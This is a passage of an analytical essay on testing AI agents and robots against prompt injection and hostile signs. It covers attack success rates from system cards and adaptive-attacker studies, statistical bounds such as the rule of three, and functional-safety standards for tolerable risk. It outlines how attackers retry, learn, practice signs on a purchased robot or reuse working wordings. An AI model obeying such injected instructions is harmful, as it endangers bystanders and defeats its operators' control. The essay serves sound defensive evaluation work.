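The Decoder's headline referred to another result, in which no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. In September, none succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. Both results are encouraging, and they apply to the model with safeguards rather than the model alone. But in the September test, Anthropic's testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who studied the current safeguards might find an attack that works.

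A February system card reported that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. By September, the stronger Shade attacker was succeeding in every coding scenario against Opus 5, a newer model. The tests may have differed in other ways, but the February result would have been a poor basis for assuming that coding agents were safe from prompt injection.

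Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the small Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's most advanced models against adaptive attackers, but did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so the September figures no longer describe its newest models.

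### The chance of at least one success

If someone tries an attack many times, a low rate per attempt can become a high chance of at least one success. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

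1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a robot obeys each hostile sign with probability *p* = 1%, independently of the others, the chance that it ignores all of the next *k* = 100 signs is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that it obeys at least one is therefore about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, as figures for an older model show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave the success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The last column applies the formula to the one-attempt rate.

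| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula's estimate is fairly close after ten attempts but far too high after 100, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The attack succeeds early in the easy ones, so most later attempts are on scenarios where it has little chance.

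Suppose, as an extreme case, that a hostile sign always works at one poorly lit street corner and never works at the other 99. The attempt-level rate is 1%. An attacker at a randomly chosen corner has a 1% chance of success, and trying the sign 100 times there doesn't raise it, although the formula gives 63%. But an attacker who knows about the poorly lit corner will go there and succeed every time.

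More generally, if the odds differ between scenarios and the attacker learns nothing between attempts, the formula overstates the share of scenarios with at least one success. This is because (1 − *p*)^*k* is a convex function of *p*. For Opus 5's 2.68% rate and 200 attempts per scenario, the formula predicts at least one success in practically all 40 scenarios, but Anthropic reported 27.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure should do better on later attempts. Jain, Hartmann and Li tested this in *Adaptive Adversaries*, using language models as attackers in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw the defending model's earlier replies and could change its approach, while the defending model treated each message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first message and 8.3% to 19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds.

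Much of that rise could have come from the extra tries alone. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would give a 14% chance of at least one success, which is within the reported range. To separate the effect of retrying from the effect of learning from replies, researchers would have to compare this attacker with one that gets 15 tries but never sees the replies. The total matters more than the cause to whoever deploys the robot, since real attackers can both retry and learn.

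Jain and colleagues also found that three attacking models together discovered up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. A developer who tests with a single attacker could miss more than half of the attacks that several would find. The defending models also had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario 60% of attacks succeeded against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

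The formula is no help after the first success, because the attacker can often reuse the wording that worked, as in Dorzhiev's label experiments.

For these reasons, developers should measure the success rate after 10, 100 or more attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for one. The formula is still useful as a warning that a small rate per attempt can become a large one over many attempts. If a supplier reports only the rate per attempt, such as 1%, the customer should ask how many attempts an attacker would get.

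### How strong should the test attacker be?

Anthropic argues that its Shade results exaggerate the danger from real attackers. Shade practices on the scenarios that Anthropic later uses to score it, and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone will notice. Anthropic calls the threat model behind the stronger version "highly permissive", but considers it a useful stress test and plans to make it the company's main test for coding agents.

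Nasr and colleagues favor the standard assumption in computer security that the attacker knows how the defense works and has ample computing power. Otherwise, a low success rate may only mean that the testers ran out of money or patience. They add that no one should treat a defense as secure in the way good encryption is if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours.

Both positions are reasonable. Testing with a strong attacker shows whether the defense can be broken, but a deployment decision also depends on how many people have the skill, access and motive to break it. Anthropic's objection is convincing for a coding agent inside a company, where an outsider can't see the agent's instructions or files and may get only a few chances to plant an attack. The objection is much weaker for a robot that anyone, including an attacker, can buy.

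An attacker who buys the robot gets the same model, guardrail and cameras as every other customer with that version. They can test signs on it in a garage for weeks without anyone reporting the failures, so the first sign a victim's robot sees may be one that already worked. Robey and colleagues tested RoboPAIR on a robot dog that was already on sale to the public, so this kind of access is realistic.

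Practicing an attack on a physical robot is slow, which gives the developer some protection. If each try takes five minutes, 200 tries take about 17 hours, which a determined person could fit into a week of evenings. But according to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known gradient-based attack makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps to find one short string of text. At five minutes each, those 256,000 queries would take nearly two and a half years without a break.

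The attacker may be able to avoid this delay by feeding photographs directly to the model, or to a similar one, and using the robot only for a final check. Burbano and colleagues used stored images this way to find their signs.

The developer's chance of noticing depends partly on where the model runs. If the robot sends its camera images to a model in the cloud, the developer could look for an account whose images show hundreds of slightly different signs in one evening. If everything runs on the robot, the developer may see nothing. Anthropic's point about detection therefore applies to a purchased robot only if someone is monitoring it, and customers may reasonably dislike being monitored in their homes.

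The buyer may still not know enough about the place where the target robot works. A hospital might have added its own map, rules and approved destinations, which aren't supplied with the robot. This missing information matters less on a public pavement, which anyone can photograph, and not at all when owners jailbreak their own robots.

Driverless taxis are harder to practice on because the operator keeps the vehicles and can watch for repeated tampering. An attacker could still test signs on public roads, but each test would happen in front of the car's cameras and perhaps a passenger.

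For a mass-market robot, the rate from a well-trained attacker is a reasonable estimate of what a capable person could achieve, not a remote worst case. A single owner who succeeds can publish the method for others to use without practice, even though most owners will never try an attack. For a robot that only its operator can handle, a lower estimate may be justified if the operator can show how it restricts access and how quickly it notices repeated attempts.

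### From software agents to robots

None of Anthropic's percentages should go into a risk estimate for a robot. An attacker can hide a detailed, plausible instruction in the long files a coding agent reads, while a sign meant for a robot has room for only a few words, which must be legible to a moving camera. A coding agent can complete the attacker's task by issuing a command, whereas a robot has to carry out the movement. But anyone within earshot may be able to give a robot orders, and its guardrail has less time to check them.

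RoboGuard's attack success rate was 5.2% against an attacker who could see its internal rules, much lower than the rates for software agents. But that attacker used only about 15 queries, while Gray Swan trained Shade extensively before its test. The 5.2% is therefore weak evidence that RoboGuard would withstand an attacker with similar training.

The older model's role in Fable 5.1's results is also relevant to robots. A delivery robot might normally use a large model in the cloud and switch to a smaller one on board when it loses its connection. Testing only the large model would give the wrong residual rate for an attacker who can block the signal before holding up the sign.

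## How much testing would show that a rate is low enough?

If 300 independent attacks all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% succeed. Showing that fewer than 0.1% succeed takes about 3,000 attacks, all failing. Developers can run tests of that size, but engineers expect failure rates so low from safety equipment that demonstrating them would take thousands of robot-years. Even a huge test covers only the kinds of attack it includes, and an attacker can try others.

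### The rule of three

Suppose the delivery robot ignores all 100 hostile signs in a new test. Its measured attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. A robot that obeys 3% of such signs has about a 5% chance of ignoring 100 in a row, and a robot with a higher rate has a smaller chance, so the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3%.

For *n* independent attacks, setting the chance that they all fail, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 0.05 gives the upper bound:

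*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a test of n prompts produces no successful attacks, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur (2026) applies this rule to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If no attacks succeed in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the upper bound is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass that test 59% of the time.

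A perfect score on a small test can be weaker evidence than an imperfect score on a larger one. RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests on a real robot, which puts the upper bound on its attack success rate at about 8%. In simulation it let through about 5 of 210, for an upper bound of about 5%. But the 210 trials used only seven harmful tasks, so they were not fully independent and the 5% bound may be too low.

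### What counts as one trial?

In the September system card, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios, with 10 attempts at each. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound is about 0.27%. If only the scenarios were independent, it is about 2.7%.

The right figure depends on how closely attempts at the same scenario resemble each other. Kaur accounts for this approximately, using a standard correction that divides the total number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 10 attempts per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,100 attempts count as about 580 independent ones, and the upper bound is roughly 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 200, and the bound is 1.5%.

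A test with no successes gives no information about the correlation, because every result is the same. The tester has to estimate it from other tests or assume the worst case. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, all five successes against Opus 5 came in one scenario, which suggests the correlation can be high. The 2.7% bound is therefore safer to use.

The difference can be even larger. For some earlier browser tests, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and based each result on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, which implies only about 22 to 32 environments. If 3,000 attempts had all failed, the upper bound on the attack success rate would have been 0.1% if we count attempts, but about 10% if we count environments.

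### Thousands of robot-years

Standards for safety equipment often limit dangerous failures per hour of operation. By the rule of three, showing that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. That is about 3,400 years for one robot running day and night, or four months for a fleet of 10,000. One dangerous failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

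Engineers have known about this problem for decades. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take an average of 1,141,550 years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

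Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years because the last bugs so rarely cause failures.

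Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the state of the art. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 itself states that demonstrating such high reliability through statistical testing is very difficult.

Kalra and Paddock studied the same problem for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Traffic in the United States causes roughly one death per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive around 300 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. They concluded that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive.

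Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead, because they are much more common than deaths. He estimated that a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. This works if seat belts and airbags still keep most crashes from being fatal. It is less convincing for attacks, because an attacker can cause a crash where and when it would do the most harm.

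### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three does not account for what engineers knew about a machine before the test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) combines the test results with that earlier knowledge, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain level, and the calculation uses the least favorable assumptions consistent with that belief.

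For example, suppose the limit *L* is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Before testing, engineers have confidence *c* that the true rate is no more than a tenth of that, which we can call *r*. The least favorable assumption is that the rate is otherwise just above the limit, where it is hardest to detect. After *t* hours without a dangerous failure, their confidence that the robot meets the limit is at least:

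*c*e^(−*rt*) / [*c*e^(−*rt*) + (1 − *c*)e^(−*Lt*)]

The table shows how much testing would raise this to 95%.

| Confidence before testing | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million | 3,700 |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 950 |
| 94% | 2.1 million | 240 |
| 95% | None | None |

Engineers who start out 50% confident that the rate is low enough need slightly more testing than under the rule of three. Those who start at 94% need less than a tenth as much, but only because they were nearly convinced already. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could reduce the required driving to a feasible amount. One of the method's developers was more cautious in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post, writing that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily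 on confidence beforehand.

That prior confidence is hard to justify for an AI model. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which extends the method, points out that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance. An engineer might reasonably have 94% confidence in a mechanical speed limiter with a long service record, but the same figure would be much harder to defend for a new vision-language-action model's resistance to hostile signs.

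### Why attacks are harder to test than accidents

All of these calculations assume that the test resembles later use. That is often reasonable for a brake, whose performance depends on conditions such as roads and weather, but not for an attack success rate, because attackers search for weaknesses.

Suppose a robot obeys one in 10,000 of the hostile wordings that fit on a sign. A tester who tries 3,000 wordings at random has a 74% chance of seeing no successes, and could then correctly report that the rate is below 0.1%. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it every time.

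Kaur makes the same point more formally. A clean result on one set of inputs places no upper limit on the failure rate for another set, unless there is separate evidence that the two sets are similar. Testing more samples from the same list of known attacks doesn't solve this problem.

Developers can instead hire a red team, a group that tries to break the system and adapts as it learns. But Kaur argues that when an expert makes 100 attempts, each based on the results of the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial. Another independent trial requires a new operator or a fresh start, with nothing carried over. Showing that fewer than 1% of campaigns would succeed therefore takes 299 campaigns that all fail, far more than most developers could arrange.

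A failed campaign is also weak evidence of safety unless the red team would probably have broken an unsafe robot. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe robots and 10% of acceptably safe ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the robot is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the team instead breaks 85% of the acceptably safe robots, even five failed campaigns cut the odds by less than a factor of eight. Kaur recommends first testing the attack on a system with a known weakness. For a robot, this could mean running the same campaign with the guardrail switched off.

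Some attacks require several steps, such as learning a robot's route, blocking its connection and then holding up a sign. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which an AI agent has to complete a series of steps to do something dangerous. In the paper's example, testers try each of four steps 10 times, and every try fails. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing all four steps is at most 1%. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test supports that claim as long as the agent makes no more than 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the limit is 10 attempts.

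The smaller number is often more realistic for an attack on a robot, because an attacker who has learned the robot's route still knows it after a sign fails. The calculation also assumes that no step is easier in real use than in the test, which the test can't confirm.

### Extrapolating from smaller tests

Researchers have developed ways to estimate how often rare failures occur without running enough trials to observe many of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each request in a sample would produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. They then applied extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to the 10 riskiest requests to predict how risky the worst request in a much larger set would be.

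When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. That is impressive for such a small sample, but a forecast of 0.1% would fall within that range even if the true rate were 1%. Across their misuse tests, the method underestimated the risk from the worst request 34% of the time. It also assumes that attackers don't adapt and that later requests come from the same source as those in the sample.

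Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predicted how often jailbreaks would succeed if attackers made many more attempts. They allowed for some harmful requests being easier to get through than others. If *S*(*n*) is the share of requests that succeed at least once in *n* attempts, their estimate for a larger number *N* is:

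*S*(*N*) ≈ 1 − [1 − *S*(*n*)] × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

The researchers estimate *α* from how unevenly the successes are spread across requests. For example, if 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3, the formula predicts that about 70% will succeed within 1,000. The simpler method of assuming that any request that failed 100 times will always fail would underestimate the risk.

Feng and colleagues tested 12 combinations of attack, model and scoring method on 159 harmful requests. They used a formula to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from the results of 100. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The largest error was about 6 points, when the formula predicted 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. The predictions are accurate enough to be useful, but they apply only to the attacks and requests the researchers sampled.

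Another approach is to make failures more common during testing, then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal signals to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But even harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one sign could be badly wrong for a slightly different one.

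In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used as few as 200 trials to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Their estimates varied considerably with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as forecasts of failures in real use.

None of these four studies tested a robot. Their methods could still help a developer estimate how often a known sign would work over thousands of encounters, or how quickly the risk grows as people repeat a known kind of attack. They can't estimate the risk from a kind of attack missing from the sample.

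### Retesting after an update

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires evidence for a reliability claim to come from the software version the claim covers, and requires some road testing of each new version. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents. A developer who replaces the underlying language model can keep the structure of the safety argument but has to measure the failure probabilities again.

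Results for Claude illustrate the problem. The earlier report that all 200 coding attacks on Opus 4.6 failed would put the upper bound on the success rate at 1.5% if the attacks were independent. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. The test may also have changed between the two models.

Moving a model to a different setting can also change the rate. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attack attempts succeeded without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 57.1% even with safeguards. A robot developer should therefore test again after moving a model to a new body, adding a tool or giving the robot a different job.

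Retesting a robot against an attack success rate of around 1% is manageable, since 300 physical attacks at five minutes each take 25 hours. Retesting against a limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours is much harder. Even with 10,000 robots it takes four months, so a developer who updates the software every month could not finish testing one version before releasing the next.

Zhao and colleagues used statistical models to track how often human drivers took over during 51 months of Waymo's public road tests, a period in which the company repeatedly updated its software. Such models can show whether a system is generally improving, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that reliability doesn't always improve from one version to the next. Engineers can count results from an older version toward their prior confidence in the new one if they can explain why the update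 hasn't made those results irrelevant.

Developers also have to keep monitoring a robot that hasn't changed, because an attacker can wait until the robot has passed its tests (Singh, 2026, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*).

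## How do safety standards decide that a risk is acceptable?

Engineers estimate how often a machine would injure someone if it had no protection, choose a tolerable level of risk, and add protection until the risk falls to that level. Safety standards give detailed rules for the protection, but mostly leave companies, regulators and courts to decide what level is tolerable. The failure rates in these standards concern parts that break and mistakes in design. None of the standards described here gives an acceptable attack success rate.

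### Closing the gap

Suppose a driverless forklift works in an aisle that staff normally stay out of. Engineers estimate that someone will step in front of it once in 50 years and assume the collision would be fatal. Without protection, the risk is 0.02 deaths a year. The company decides it can tolerate 0.00001 deaths a year from this hazard, or one death in 100,000 years, so the protection has to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000.

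A scanner that stops the forklift when it detects a person would be enough if it failed no more than once in every 2,000 times it was needed. If the company also installed a gate that kept out nine people in ten, the scanner could fail once in every 200 times and the residual risk would be the same.

The answer depends heavily on the tolerable level of risk, which the company chose. TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2024), defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. An unchanged robot could therefore become unacceptable if better protection became normal elsewhere.

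Under IEC 61508, the basic standard for functional safety, good practice is to design the hazard out first, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings to users. For the forklift, this means considering a lower top speed before a scanner, and a scanner before a warning sign.

Companies that can't estimate the risk this precisely often use a matrix. An example in IEC 61508 combines six grades of likelihood with four grades of severity and sorts the combinations into four classes. A death once in 50 years falls into the worst class, which is unacceptable in any circumstances. A death once in 100,000 years falls on the border between the two middle classes. In the stricter one, the company may stop adding protection only if adding more would be impracticable or would cost grossly more than it was worth. In the other, it may stop once the cost of adding more would exceed the benefit.

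### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The measure used for each level depends on how often the function has to act. If it is needed no more than once a year, the measure is the probability that it fails when needed. If it is needed more often or continuously, the measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in | Failures when needed | ISO 13849 level |
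|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 11 to 114 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | b or c |
| SIL 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 114 to 1,140 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | d |
| SIL 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | e |
| SIL 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | None |

The forklift's scanner is allowed to fail no more than once in 2,000 times, which requires SIL 3. Adding the gate relaxes that limit to once in 200, so the scanner needs only SIL 2.

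Now suppose the company opens the aisle to staff, who step in front of the forklift several times a day. If the scanner breaks, someone will probably walk into the forklift's path before anyone repairs the scanner, so the accident rate depends mainly on how often the scanner breaks. If one dangerous failure in ten kills someone, the company can tolerate 0.0001 dangerous failures a year. Over 2,000 working hours a year, that is 5 × 10^-8 per hour, which falls within SIL 3.

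An attack on the AI model can change how often the protection has to act. Suppose someone gets the original forklift, in its closed aisle, to drive at a person once a week. A scanner that fails once in 2,000 times would then fail to stop it about once in 38 years, instead of once in 100,000 years. The scanner would be as reliable as before, but the company would have chosen it based on too low an estimate of how often it would be needed.

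ISO 13849-1, the standard for machinery control systems, has five performance levels, from a to e. Level a permits up to 10^-4 dangerous failures per hour, which is too many for SIL 1. The standard also restricts how engineers may reach each level. A single control channel with no automatic testing can reach level c at best. Level e requires two channels so that no single broken component disables the protection. The current edition, the fourth, dates from 2023. Manufacturers can use IEC 62061 instead of ISO 13849-1. It applies SILs to machinery, and IEC (2026) reissued it in a consolidated version in March.

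The second edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) is still in force. A standards catalogue lists the third edition (IEC, 2026) as still in development and says voting on it closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the committee draft of the third edition, keeps a lower limit on the failure rate a developer may claim. For a single protective system that acts often or continuously, the limit is 10^-9 dangerous failures per hour, which the drafters consider the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. The flight software that Butler and Finelli considered would need a rate ten times lower. The draft doesn't specify which safety integrity level (SIL) any particular function needs, because that depends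 on the risk in each application.

### Parts that break and designs that are wrong

The boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, which is too rare for most developers to demonstrate by testing. For hardware, engineers calculate the rate instead. They look up how often each relay, sensor and chip fails, work out which failures would disable the protection, and allow for self-tests and second channels that would catch some of them. The calculation works for these random failures because thousands of similar parts have already worn out in other machines.

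Software doesn't wear out, but if it contains a mistake, it fails whenever the conditions that trigger the mistake occur. Engineers call this a systematic failure, which has a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar.

The new IEC 61508 accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets a developer claim that a safety function achieves its target failure rate if the developer has met all the standard's requirements. For software, these include requirements for specification, design, testing and the independence of the people who check the work, and they become stricter at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 3 claim for software is therefore mostly about how carefully it was developed. The requirements are based on industry experience and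 judgment rather than on a measured link between each method and a failure rate.

Some successful attacks closely resemble systematic failures. In Dorzhiev's experiments, certain misleading labels sent the robot to the wrong place in every run, even though no component was broken. An engineer who found that a conventional speed limiter failed whenever it received a certain message would correct the limiter, even if only 3% of the messages tested had triggered the failure.

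An AI model is harder to correct than conventional safety software, in which engineers usually give each hazard its own countermeasure and test each one separately. ISO/IEC point out that a developer who adds training data to address one risk may change how the model handles others, and can't easily test the effect on each. For example, training a robot to ignore a hostile sign might make it slower to obey a genuine warning. Developers who can't reliably remove the fault end up reporting a rate, even though the standard doesn't use one to handle such faults.

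### How car makers grade hazards

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that people may not survive. Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Together, the three grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough.

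If none of the three grades is zero, their sum gives the level. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM. Losing all the brakes can kill (S3), matters on most journeys (E4) and is very hard for a driver to handle (C3), so the total is 10. Losing only the rear brakes leaves the driver some control. If engineers grade that C2, the total falls to 9 and the level to C.

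Exposure measures how much of the time the car spends in the dangerous situation, not how often the fault occurs. A fault that matters only on icy roads therefore gets a lower grade than one that matters in ordinary traffic. This is sensible for a worn cable, because nothing times its failure to coincide with ice, but an attacker with a hostile sign might wait for icy roads.

Controllability also changes when nobody is driving. A human driver might recover from a sudden swerve, but in a driverless taxi only the software and other road users can act to avoid harm. Many hazards move up to C3 as a result, so a function rated ASIL B in an ordinary car may need ASIL C or D in the taxi.

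In ISO 26262, an ASIL describes a hazard and how carefully engineers must guard against it. It isn't a failure rate, although the standard does set numerical targets for random hardware failures, including fewer than 10^-8 per hour at ASIL D. The standard provides no official conversion from ASILs to SILs, but manufacturers often compare ASIL D with SIL 3. The 2018 edition is current, and ISO closed comments on a working draft of the next edition on 3 March 2026.

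### Where the tolerable level comes from

None of this determines how many deaths a year are tolerable. ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists four rules that a developer might use to decide, but it gives no figures and does not choose between the rules.

British law requires employers to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Since a 1949 court case about the death of a miner, an employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a fleet of driverless minibuses causes an average of 0.1 deaths a year and a better sensor would halve that. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the sensor is worth £100,000 a year. The operator would have to fit it if it cost £50,000 a year, and could probably refuse if it cost £5 million a year. It would be debatable whether a cost of £200,000 a year was grossly disproportionate.

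The UK's Health and Safety Executive sets upper and lower limits for this calculation. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in all but exceptional cases. Below 1 in a million, it regards the risk as broadly acceptable and usually doesn't ask for further reductions. Between these limits, the operator has to show that further reductions aren't reasonably practicable. Accidents that could kill many people at once have separate limits.

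France requires a new public transport system on rails or another fixed guideway to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one, a rule known as GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"). A new train can therefore be worse in one respect, such as door accidents, if it is sufficiently better in others. The rule avoids putting a price on a life, but it is hard to apply to a humanoid robot that walks among shoppers, because the robot has no obvious predecessor to compare it with.

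The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children aged 5 to 15. The railway standard that describes the rule gives this rate as 2 in 10,000 a year. The rule assumes that a person may be exposed to about 20 technical systems and allows each one to add a twentieth of that rate, which gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. The number 20 is a rough guess. Child mortality in Germany has since fallen well below the original figure, so updating the calculation would give a stricter limit.

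Positive risk balance compares the harm caused by automated vehicles with the harm caused by human drivers. An ethics commission appointed by the German government adopted this standard in 2017, requiring automated driving to cause less harm overall than human driving. The result depends on which drivers are included, because an average that covers drunk and exhausted drivers is easier to beat than the record of a sober, attentive one. Overall harm can also fall while some groups become less safe, for instance if fewer passengers die but more cyclists do.

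These rules can give different answers for the same vehicle. Suppose a city wants to replace the human-driven minibuses on one route with driverless ones. A regular passenger's yearly chance of death would be 3 in 100,000 on the driverless minibuses, compared with 5 in 100,000 on the old ones and 1 in 100,000 on a tram along the same street.

| Rule | Figure for comparison | Is 3 in 100,000 acceptable? |
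|---|---|---|
| ALARP and the UK limits | 10 in 100,000 (upper limit), 0.1 in 100,000 (broadly acceptable) | Only if further reductions aren't reasonably practicable |
| GAMAB | 5 in 100,000 (old minibuses) or 1 in 100,000 (tram) | Yes against the minibuses, no against the tram |
| MEM | 1 in 100,000 | No |
| Positive risk balance | 5 in 100,000 (human drivers) | Yes |

The disagreement can also go the other way. A pavement robot that exposed a pedestrian to a risk of 0.5 in 100,000 would pass the German mortality rule, but it would probably fail a comparison with the couriers it replaced, because couriers on foot almost never kill anyone in a collision.

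Under a strict positive risk balance, deaths from attacks are added to deaths from ordinary crashes, so a driverless car that prevented enough ordinary crashes could be acceptable even if most attacks on it succeeded. Under ALARP, its operator would still have to stop those attacks if a reasonably cheap defense existed, however many lives the car saved elsewhere. ALARP seems the better rule for attacks, because a good record in ordinary traffic doesn't justify leaving an easily fixed weakness in place. But it doesn't set a fixed attack success rate, since the acceptable rate changes whenever a better or cheaper defense appears.

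### Hazards without a fault

A driverless car can cause an accident even when every component works and the software behaves as designed. For example, it might brake hard on a motorway because its camera sees a life-size picture of a cyclist on the back of a van. ISO 26262 doesn't deal with this well because it covers hazards from malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise because the design isn't good enough for the situation.

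Developers who use ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, such as the picture on the van. They classify the situations a car may meet as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. They address known hazardous situations by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive, and search for unknown ones, usually through simulation and long road tests. The developer sets the acceptance criterion, such as fewer crashes per million kilometers than human drivers have, because the standard doesn't supply a number. The developer then works out how much testing would be needed as evidence that the car meets the criterion.

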